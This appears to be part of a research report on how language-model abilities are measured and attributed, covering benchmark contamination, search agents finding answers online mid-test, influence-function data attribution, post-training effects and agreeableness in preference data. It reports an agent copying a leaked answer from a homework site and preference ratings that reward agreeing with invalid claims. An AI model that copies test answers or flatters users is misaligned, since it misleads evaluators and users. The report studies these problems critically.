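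Rewording still lowers the scores of more recent models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects. When the questions referred to things indirectly, accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. These two subjects also had high contamination rates in the paper's separate search for the questions' wording.

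That is consistent with recall, but law and ethics questions can depend on a single phrase, so indirect wording may make them harder for anyone. The test also had only about 17 questions per subject. The paper's other methods gave very different estimates of contamination. The search for matching wording flagged 13.8% of 513 questions, while a test of whether the models could reconstruct parts of the questions flagged 72.5% on average.

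### Asking new or private questions

If a question depends on something that happened after the developers collected the training data, the model can't have memorised the answer. Private questions can also rule out memorisation, provided they stay private.

In 2024 researchers wrote roughly a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, to match the difficulty of GSM8K. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the scores of the strongest models at the time hardly dropped. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes another study from that period, in which GPT-4 did much worse on medium and hard competition problems released after its training cut-off.

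*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the idea to search agents, which are models that look things up on the web over many steps. It first tests models without search tools on an older benchmark, BrowseComp, whose questions are supposed to require long searches. Given four attempts at each question, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of them. It may have seen the questions before, or it may have used general knowledge to guess who or what the clues described. Either way, some of the answers credited to search skill on BrowseComp could be produced without searching.

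The researchers then had people write 335 new questions. Each depended on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days, such as the details of a software vulnerability. Checkers discarded any question that older pages could answer. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, they did much worse than on BrowseComp:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
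| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the drops as 25 to 40 points, but across all 11 models they range from 13.8 to 35.8. Harder questions would also produce a drop, so the researchers had a separate group of people try both benchmarks. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which makes prior knowledge a good explanation for much of the models' drop. Many altered-question tests lack this kind of control. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models but beat five of them on the new questions, so BrowseComp rankings partly reflect how much each model already knows.

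Later models may train on the same news or on the benchmark itself, so new questions don't stay new. A new question can also be of a very familiar type, as new school arithmetic problems nearly always are. A correct answer to such a question rules out recall of that answer but doesn't show how far the ability extends. Private questions stay new for longer, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

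### Answers found online during the test

A model with web access can find a benchmark's answers while it is taking the test, even if its training data never contained them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), testing Alibaba's search agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. In one case, the agent was reasoning through a question when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained both the question and the answer. It then dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

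Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leak. A search may return links to the benchmark or to sites that host its questions, or a page may contain a question without its answer, or with it. Only pages with the answer consistently helped the agent. On MedQA, which comes from US medical licensing exams, 7.7% of the agent's provisional answers were right just before such a leak and 89.7% just after it. The first figure is artificially low because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't yet given an answer.

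The effect on the overall score is much smaller. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. It came across the answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions. Without those questions, its score with search is still about 85%, so leaked answers may account for only a few points of the improvement. They could have helped more if the agent searched longest on the questions it found hardest, since longer searches are more likely to turn up an answer page. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% across the six benchmarks.

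For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could hardly have raised its score. It would have answered most of the questions correctly without those pages, so a search log full of them would give the wrong impression of where its answers came from. The 97% isn't clear evidence of medical ability either, because MedQA has been public for years and its questions may have been in the model's training data.

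Restricting a search agent to reputable sources may not stop it from finding benchmark answers. Another agent, Valyu, seems to rely on curated collections such as PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It found none of the MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend testing every agent on the same closed collection of documents and publishing its searches so that others can check what it found.

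### One model, two setups

Even when the questions are private, a score doesn't measure the model alone, because it also depends on the software around the model. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models on unpublished games, so a high score is unlikely to come from recalling solutions.

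In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups in which the previous version of the model scored 62.7% (standard) and 99.9% (adapted). In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The setup affected how much GPT-6 Astra's score depended on reasoning effort. When the testers reduced the effort from the maximum to low, its standard score fell from 62.7% to 17.5%, but its adapted score fell only from 98.6% to 98.0%.

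In this report's terms, the extra points come from the context, but that context consists of what the model has already seen and worked out in the game, so nobody else has supplied the answer. It is reasonable to credit the 100% to GPT-6.2 Astra's ability together with a working memory, and the 70.3% to the same model when it must choose what to write down.

The more useful score depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in that setup. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players don't forget their unwritten thoughts between moves.

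A poor setup can also hide an ability altogether. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the setup retained its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

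## Tracing an answer to training documents

The strict test of whether a training document contributed to an answer is to retrain the model without that document, but doing this for each of the hundreds of millions of documents in a pretraining set would take too much compute. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the result of retraining.

Influence functions come from statistics, where Frank Hampel described them in 1974. Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to apply them to language models with at least 810 million parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

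### The influence function

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) set out the derivation in *Under the Influence*, a test of these methods. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on a document $z$ when the model has weights $\theta$. Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ documents. If one document $z$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best weights shift to

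$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\right].$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is ordinary training. With $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the document's own term in the sum, which amounts to removing it. The rest takes four steps:

1. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so $\frac1n\sum_i\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon))=0$. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases.
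2. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$, gives $H\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the slopes of the average loss change as the weights move. In other words, it measures curvature.
3. Solving for the shift in the weights gives $\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$.
4. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the answer $q$ gives the effect on that answer. With $\varepsilon=-1/n$, removing $z$ raises the answer's loss by about $\frac1n\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$.

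The factor $1/n$ is the same for every document, so a ranking can leave it out:

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Reading from the right, the document's gradient describes the pull that this document exerts on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into the distance the weights would move if it disappeared, given that all the other documents are pulling too. The query gradient describes how sensitive the answer is to movement in each weight. A positive score means that the answer would become less probable without the document. (Some papers reverse the sign because they measure the effect of adding the document.)

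A model with two weights illustrates the effect of curvature. Suppose the query gradient is $(2,1)$, document A's gradient is $(1,0)$, and document B's is $(0,2)$. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so its inverse is diagonal with entries 1/4 and 1.

| | Without curvature | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Document A | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 2 × ¼ × 1 = 0.5 |
| Document B | 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |

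Multiplying the gradients alone gives A and B the same score. But the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The other documents therefore constrain the first weight more strongly, and removing A would hardly change it. Removing B would change the second weight more, so B matters four times as much as A. With 1,000 training documents, the formula predicts that removing B would raise the loss by 2/1,000, making the answer about 0.2% less probable. A single document usually has a small effect, even when it ranks first.

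### Four approximations

The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. For 8 billion weights it would have 64 quintillion entries, too many for any computer to store or invert. Each document's gradient is also a list of 8 billion numbers. The practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid these two problems.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian, as in the "without curvature" column. It takes little compute, but it treats every weight as equally easy to change.

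EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, keeps an approximate Hessian that ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient at each token is the product of two shorter lists, the signals entering the layer and the error signals at its output. If these two are statistically independent, two small tables can replace the layer's full Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a trillion Hessian entries, but the two small tables have only a million entries each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction, which the simpler K-FAC does not do.

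TRAK compresses the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix. This roughly preserves how well any two gradients line up, so a few thousand numbers can replace the billions in each gradient. TRAK estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary across documents.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined several of these ideas in TrackStar, which they designed for a whole pretraining set. It computes

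$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V}$$

for the document and for the query, scales both results to length one, and multiplies them. Dividing by $\sqrt V$, the typical size of each weight's gradient, stops a few weights with huge gradients from dominating. $P$ is the random compression, down to 65,536 numbers. $R$ estimates the curvature from the training documents and the test questions together. Including the questions reduces the weight of anything they all share, such as the template "is located in the following country".

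Scaling each gradient to length one keeps documents with large gradients from topping the list for every question, but it also discards the gradient's size. In the two-weight example, with the exact Hessian in place of $R$ and without the other corrections, A and B would therefore tie again at 0.71. TrackStar measures how closely a document's effect on the weights is directed toward this answer, rather than how much the answer would change without the document.

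### The assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train a language model that far, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small positive number to the curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Bae and others showing that such remedies shift the estimate away from the effect of removing a document. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against a related quantity defined for networks that have not converged, rather than against full retraining.

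Retraining is also partly random. A model trained on the same documents in a different order gives somewhat different answers, and this variation can be larger than the effect of one document.

Other methods avoid the assumption of a minimum by following a document's effect through the recorded steps of training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that most of the formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers nearly always use AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They derived a version for AdamW and compared its rankings with those from retraining runs that left an example out of one step. For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For the newer Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.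 The correction is worth making, but the estimates can still be poor at high learning rates.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence scores predict the effect of changing the training data, using four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on whether a model declines unanswerable questions, then deleted the top-ranked examples or counted them twice. The effects were weak and sometimes went the wrong way. Behaviour did shift in the intended direction when they kept the instructions and rewrote the responses, either as refusals or as attempts to answer, and it shifted more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. The scores therefore identified relevant examples but did not reliably predict the effect of changing their weight.

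### Showing a procedure and stating a fact

With these reservations, influence functions can add evidence about whether a model recalls its answers or works them out. A recalled answer should depend on a few documents that contain it, while an answer worked out by a general procedure should depend a little on many documents that use the same method.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for each of 80 questions. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half were simple mathematics. The smaller model was given two-step arithmetic, the larger one linear equations, and both were given problems on the slope of a line.

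For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did, even when it was present elsewhere in the 5 million documents, and the intermediate results usually didn't appear either. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence the others by a similar amount. This correlation between questions of the same type held in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, and was largely absent for the factual questions. For most of the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

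This supports the view that the models had learned a procedure. But Ruis and colleagues chose easy questions that the models usually got right, and the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the sample may have left out a text that stated an answer. To test the scores, they removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

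Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 160 billion tokens of English web text. They searched the whole collection, rather than a sample, for the sources of facts such as the country where Carleton College is located. They then checked whether each document they found stated the fact, and tested whether it affected the model by taking one extra training step on the document and measuring the change in the right answer's probability.

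BM25, the search-engine formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, was better than TrackStar at finding text that stated the fact, but worse at finding text that changed the probability of the answer. Some of the influential documents stated the fact, while others strengthened the model's associations with the type of relation, a common entity or a name. For instance, a page about several other American colleges could make "USA" a more likely answer for Carleton even if the page never mentioned Carleton.

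However, the extra training step measures how a document affects the model now, not how it affected the model during the original training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a document that helped form a capability may add little once the model has learned from it. A page that taught the model about Carleton early in training could therefore have little effect in this test, which may explain some of the gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer.

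Chang and colleagues also found that the most influential texts were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained on more data. In contrast, Ruis and colleagues found the answer less often for the larger model (12 of 40 questions) than for the smaller one (22 of 40). This is weak evidence about size, because the samples were small and only 16 of the questions were the same for both models.

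The way researchers pose the query can also favour superficial matches. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that a score based on one particular answer depends too much on its wording. They replaced the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", then looked for the examples behind that trait in fine-tuning sets that mixed harmless and harmful material. Filtering the data with this method reduced the trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions. The method suits questions about behaviour, but it is less obvious how it would help to trace a single fact, where the particular answer is what we want to explain.

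### Retraining without the relevant sentences

In most of this work, nobody knows which documents caused the answer. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues made the cause easier to identify. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and removed every training sentence their filters identified as having it. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. Those answers presumably depended on the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank such sentences highest.

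The models had the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. To isolate the rule, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one. Precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property. These are the results for the largest training set:

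| Correct / incorrect | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered | Gradient similarity precision | TrackStar precision | K-FAC precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
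| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best influence method on all four rules, but its precision ranged from 30% to 86%. Many of its apparent misses were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine words. BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", where the correct sentences share an obvious word with the question. It matched K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse than K-FAC on the other two rules.

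For facts, the researchers used a multiple-choice benchmark of relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They credited a model with a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. The best precision was 35% for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

To test whether the models needed the sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, the researchers removed those sentences from the training data. If one of the entities was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned only that entity. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell from 18.8% by only 3.7 points for Common Corpus, and from 20.5% by 3.2 points for Wikipedia. The models trained on the filtered data lost 52 and 261 facts, respectively.

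The small fall in accuracy is a little misleading. The full Common Corpus model got only about 113 of the 601 facts right, and the filtered model got 52 of those wrong, which is nearly half. Accuracy fell only slightly because the filtered model also got about 30 facts right that the full model had got wrong. The filtered Wikipedia model lost about 40% of the facts its full version had got right and gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of these gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, with Warsaw removed, the model could answer Prague for the capital of the Czech Republic. The full and filtered models also saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once, so some facts could have changed in either direction by chance. We therefore can't be sure that all 52 losses came from removing the sentences. It is also striking that each filtered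 model still got right more than half of the facts its full version had.

The top-ranked sentences suggest how a fact might survive. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different country or none. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling every gradient to the same length gives extra weight to a single name in a short text.

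The scoring counted sentences that named only one entity as misses, even though the researchers had removed some of them as possible evidence. If such sentences helped the model learn, the 26% and 35% are too low. But a person who asked for the source of "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would still be disappointed by most of the list.

### Teaching a model invented facts

Making up a fact removes the remaining uncertainty about where a model learned it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in a benchmark called CATT, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 50 invented functions, each of which returned a fixed value whatever the input. The function names and values were new tokens, so pretraining couldn't have supplied the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in styles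 that ranged from tutorials to test files. The researchers banned the phrase "The output of" from those documents and used it in the test question.

The researchers varied the number of documents that taught each fact. If 30 documents taught a fact, they took the 30 documents an attribution method ranked highest and measured recall, the share of the teaching documents that were among them. Random ranking would give a recall of 0.02.

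| Documents per fact | TRAK | TRAK, less compression | EK-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall collapsed partly because each gradient was compressed to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000 numbers, recall still fell, but only to 0.51. Gradient similarity and a simplified TrackStar did badly throughout.

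Yu and colleagues kept the total amount of training roughly constant, so the model went through each document 200 times when each fact had one document and only four times when each fact had 50. Lower recall could reflect fewer passes over each document as well as more documents containing the same fact.

BM25 scored perfectly because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents. But BM25 uses no information about the model, so it would return the same documents for a model that had never been trained on them. In this experiment, those documents were also the causes of the answer, because the design guaranteed that nothing else could have taught the model the fact. Outside such an experiment, BM25 provides only corroborative attribution.

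Yu and colleagues made the test harder by adding one-line documents in the same form as the question, each giving the right value for the wrong function. TRAK's recall fell to 0.01 or less, and EK-FAC's never rose above 0.18. BM25 still scored between 0.89 and 1.00. In another task, the model learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues, such as that a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue. EK-FAC averaged 0.19 on this task, and BM25 averaged 1.00.

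The influence methods weren't failing for lack of a signal. Most of a document's tokens have nothing to do with the fact, and averaging over all of them dilutes the few that do. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},\qquad L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the model has learned a function's value and predicts it with probability 0.99. The factor $1-p$ is then 0.01. For an incidental word with probability 0.20, the factor is 0.80. Because the model hasn't learned to predict the incidental word, that word gets 80 times the weight of the token that states the fact.

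Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds gradients, which omit this factor, and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In the test with the misleading one-line documents and 50 documents per fact, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. The top ten tokens alone raised it to 0.30, log-odds alone to 0.35, and the two together to 1.00. Averaged over all the tasks, the combination improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. The queue rules remained difficult, and EK-FAC averaged only 0.55 on them.

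The derivation includes the factor $1-p$ because training minimised the usual loss. A score without it is a better guide to where the model learned the fact, but no longer estimates the effect of removing one document. Dropping the factor still seems to help in practice. On an older benchmark of real facts, the researchers removed the documents each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 40% with TRAK's log-odds ranking, compared with 8% with its usual ranking. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%, although choosing the top ten tokens made little difference there.

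### When many texts teach one fact

The CATT results also call for caution because low scores for the right documents are not necessarily mistakes. When 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should make almost no difference, so a perfect estimate of that effect would be close to zero for all 50. In CATT, a method succeeds if it finds the documents that taught the fact, which is a reasonable goal but not quite the one in the derivation.

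This is the problem of the overdetermined answer again, within the training data. Imagine that the model gives the right value with probability 0.99 after training on all 50 documents, 0.98 after training on any 49, and 0.02 after training on none. Removing any one document lowers the probability by 0.01, and these 50 individual effects add up to 0.50, but removing all 50 documents lowers it by 0.97. Matlin and colleagues point out more generally that the sum of document scores doesn't equal the effect of the group. To find out what a group contributed, researchers have to decide which documents belong in it and test them together.

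For real facts, it is hard to decide which training documents count as evidence, because they may include texts that don't state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues review studies in which models answered correctly although the researchers had found no text that mentioned both entities. The models may have learned which answers are common, or transferred something from related facts. For example, a model might answer that someone with a Polish surname was born in Poland because that is true of most such people in its training data. Even if the answer is right, no document is its source in the sense a reader would expect. The model is guessing from a pattern rather than recalling a text, and this is a poor sort of ability because the same guess would be wrong for someone with a Polish surname born in Chicago.

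Researchers may also remove text in units that are too large. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and others, who traced toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but damaged the model's general performance. Penalising particular clusters of tokens during training instead reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Much as in CATT, the relevant signal was in short passages inside otherwise harmless documents.

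When a fact comes from scattered evidence, an accurate list of the ten most influential documents can still account for very little of the answer. A more informative report would describe what kinds of text appear in the list and how the answer changes when researchers remove all text of one kind from the training data. Measuring that change requires retraining the model, which influence functions were meant to avoid.

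### Model size and access to the data

Nobody has run a controlled test of this kind on a leading commercial model. The largest model Sindlinger and colleagues trained had about 356 million parameters. CATT used a model with 4 billion parameters, but it taught the facts by fine-tuning, which also damaged the model. With ten documents per fact, Qwen's score on a general knowledge test fell from 49.5% to 31.5%. In the larger studies, there was no known set of documents that caused each answer. Chang and colleagues covered all 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, while Ruis and colleagues reached 35 billion parameters by sampling 2.5 billion tokens and using only 80 questions.

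Computing and storage requirements explain much of the difference. Ruis and colleagues say that ranking the whole pretraining set for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself. TrackStar avoids repeating the work by storing a compressed gradient for every document, but for C4 that means storing about 24 trillion numbers. In the CATT experiments, a job that ran EK-FAC and two simpler methods on 5,000 short documents took 39 hours on one data-centre processor, whereas BM25 takes seconds.

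Access is a harder limit, because an influence function needs the model's weights and training documents, and developers of closed models publish neither. Outsiders therefore can't calculate influence for those models and have to rely on testing them with altered and new questions. The developers could calculate it themselves, and could apply the same methods to post-training data, including the judgments used in preference training.

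Most of the pretraining studies also do not explain a chatbot's final answer. Grosse and colleagues analysed pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant whose responses they studied. They say their results concern how a response became part of the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

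## What preference training and reinforcement learning add to a pretrained model

Comparing an assistant with its base model can show what post-training contributed to an answer, but the result depends on how much help the base model gets. It might get one attempt at a bare question, or it might get a carefully written prompt, a few worked examples or 64 attempts. If the base model matches the assistant with only a little help, pretraining probably supplied most of what the answer needed.

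### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and others proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, using "alignment" to mean fitting a model to its users' requests. They hypothesized that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. Their main evidence was that training on 1,000 examples was enough to turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant.

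*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reviews other evidence for the hypothesis. Many researchers have adapted models by training a small set of added weights, often less than 1% of the total. Lin and others used a well-designed prompt to get a base model to follow instructions, without changing its weights.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the layers that fine-tuning changes most are not necessarily the ones where it helps most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base and fine-tuned versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had very similar internal activity up to layer 56 and diverged mainly after that. This looks like a change of style, since the last layers are closest to the choice of words. However, when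 Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only the middle layers of a smaller model, it scored 37.5% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, compared with 28% when they applied the same method to every layer.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis argue that if post-training only changes the format, a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance. Raghavendra and others, and separately Lambert, found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more training. Chen and others counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could use it after retraining only its output layer, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. Retraining that layer didn't produce good results on GSM8K, so they concluded that learning to reason is more than superficial.

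Part of this disagreement is about words. The original hypothesis didn't define "capabilities", or specify how good a lightly adapted model had to be.

### Measuring adaptation in kilobytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced "superficial" with a quantity they could estimate. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they consider every program $P$ that reaches the target, and call the length of the shortest one the task's complexity:

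$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

The conditional complexity, $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights $\theta$, which don't count towards its length.

To score 90% on school arithmetic problems, a program written from scratch would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the calculations, so it would presumably be very long. A program with access to a pretrained model might need only a prompt and a few lines of code. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. "Short" has no natural cut-off, so the researchers plotted program length against score.

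Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. The researchers built their programs from prompts, fine-tuning examples or small sets of added weights. They used the model to compress the prompts and examples, so text the model could easily predict took up little space.

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Adapting Olmo 3 32B with a 545-byte program raised its score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. For English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best scores on following detailed instructions required a larger program, slightly over 1.25 megabytes, compared with the terabytes of data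 used in pretraining.

These lengths don't include the work of finding the program, which could involve training on a whole dataset. A short program may also add something essential, just as the rules of chess fit on a page but are necessary to play the game.

Post-training makes the necessary program much shorter. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes. Before post-training, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed about 6.2 gigabytes. This is roughly the size of a complete new set of weights, so the change is hard to call superficial.

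SmolLM3's best score across the programs that the researchers tried also rose with post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Post-training therefore seems to have done more than make an existing ability easier to reach, although the researchers may have missed a program that works better on the pretrained version. The post-training data also included GSM8K's training questions, so some of the gain may come from practice at that type of question.

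### What preference data rewards

Preference training can also instil habits, such as the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Auditing the ratings is one way to predict which habits it will instil. An auditor measures a property such as length or politeness in both answers of each pair, and counts how often people preferred the answer with more of it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured agreeableness in three public collections of ratings. HH-RLHF contains judgments by crowdworkers for Anthropic, Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment contains judgments by annotators in five countries. For conversations in which the user made a claim, a language model judged whether the claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging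 the claim to explicitly validating it. The model agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

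Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, so the preference was modest and varied by dataset.

Annotators' preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. For valid factual claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 4 points in Community Alignment. Agreement with invalid claims is more worrying. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That seems too reassuring for Chatbot Arena, where the gap was larger for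 these invalid claims than for valid factual ones.

When an assistant agrees with a user's correct claim, the agreement is hard to attribute because it may come from knowledge of the subject or from a habit of agreeing. Testing the assistant on similar false claims would help distinguish the two.

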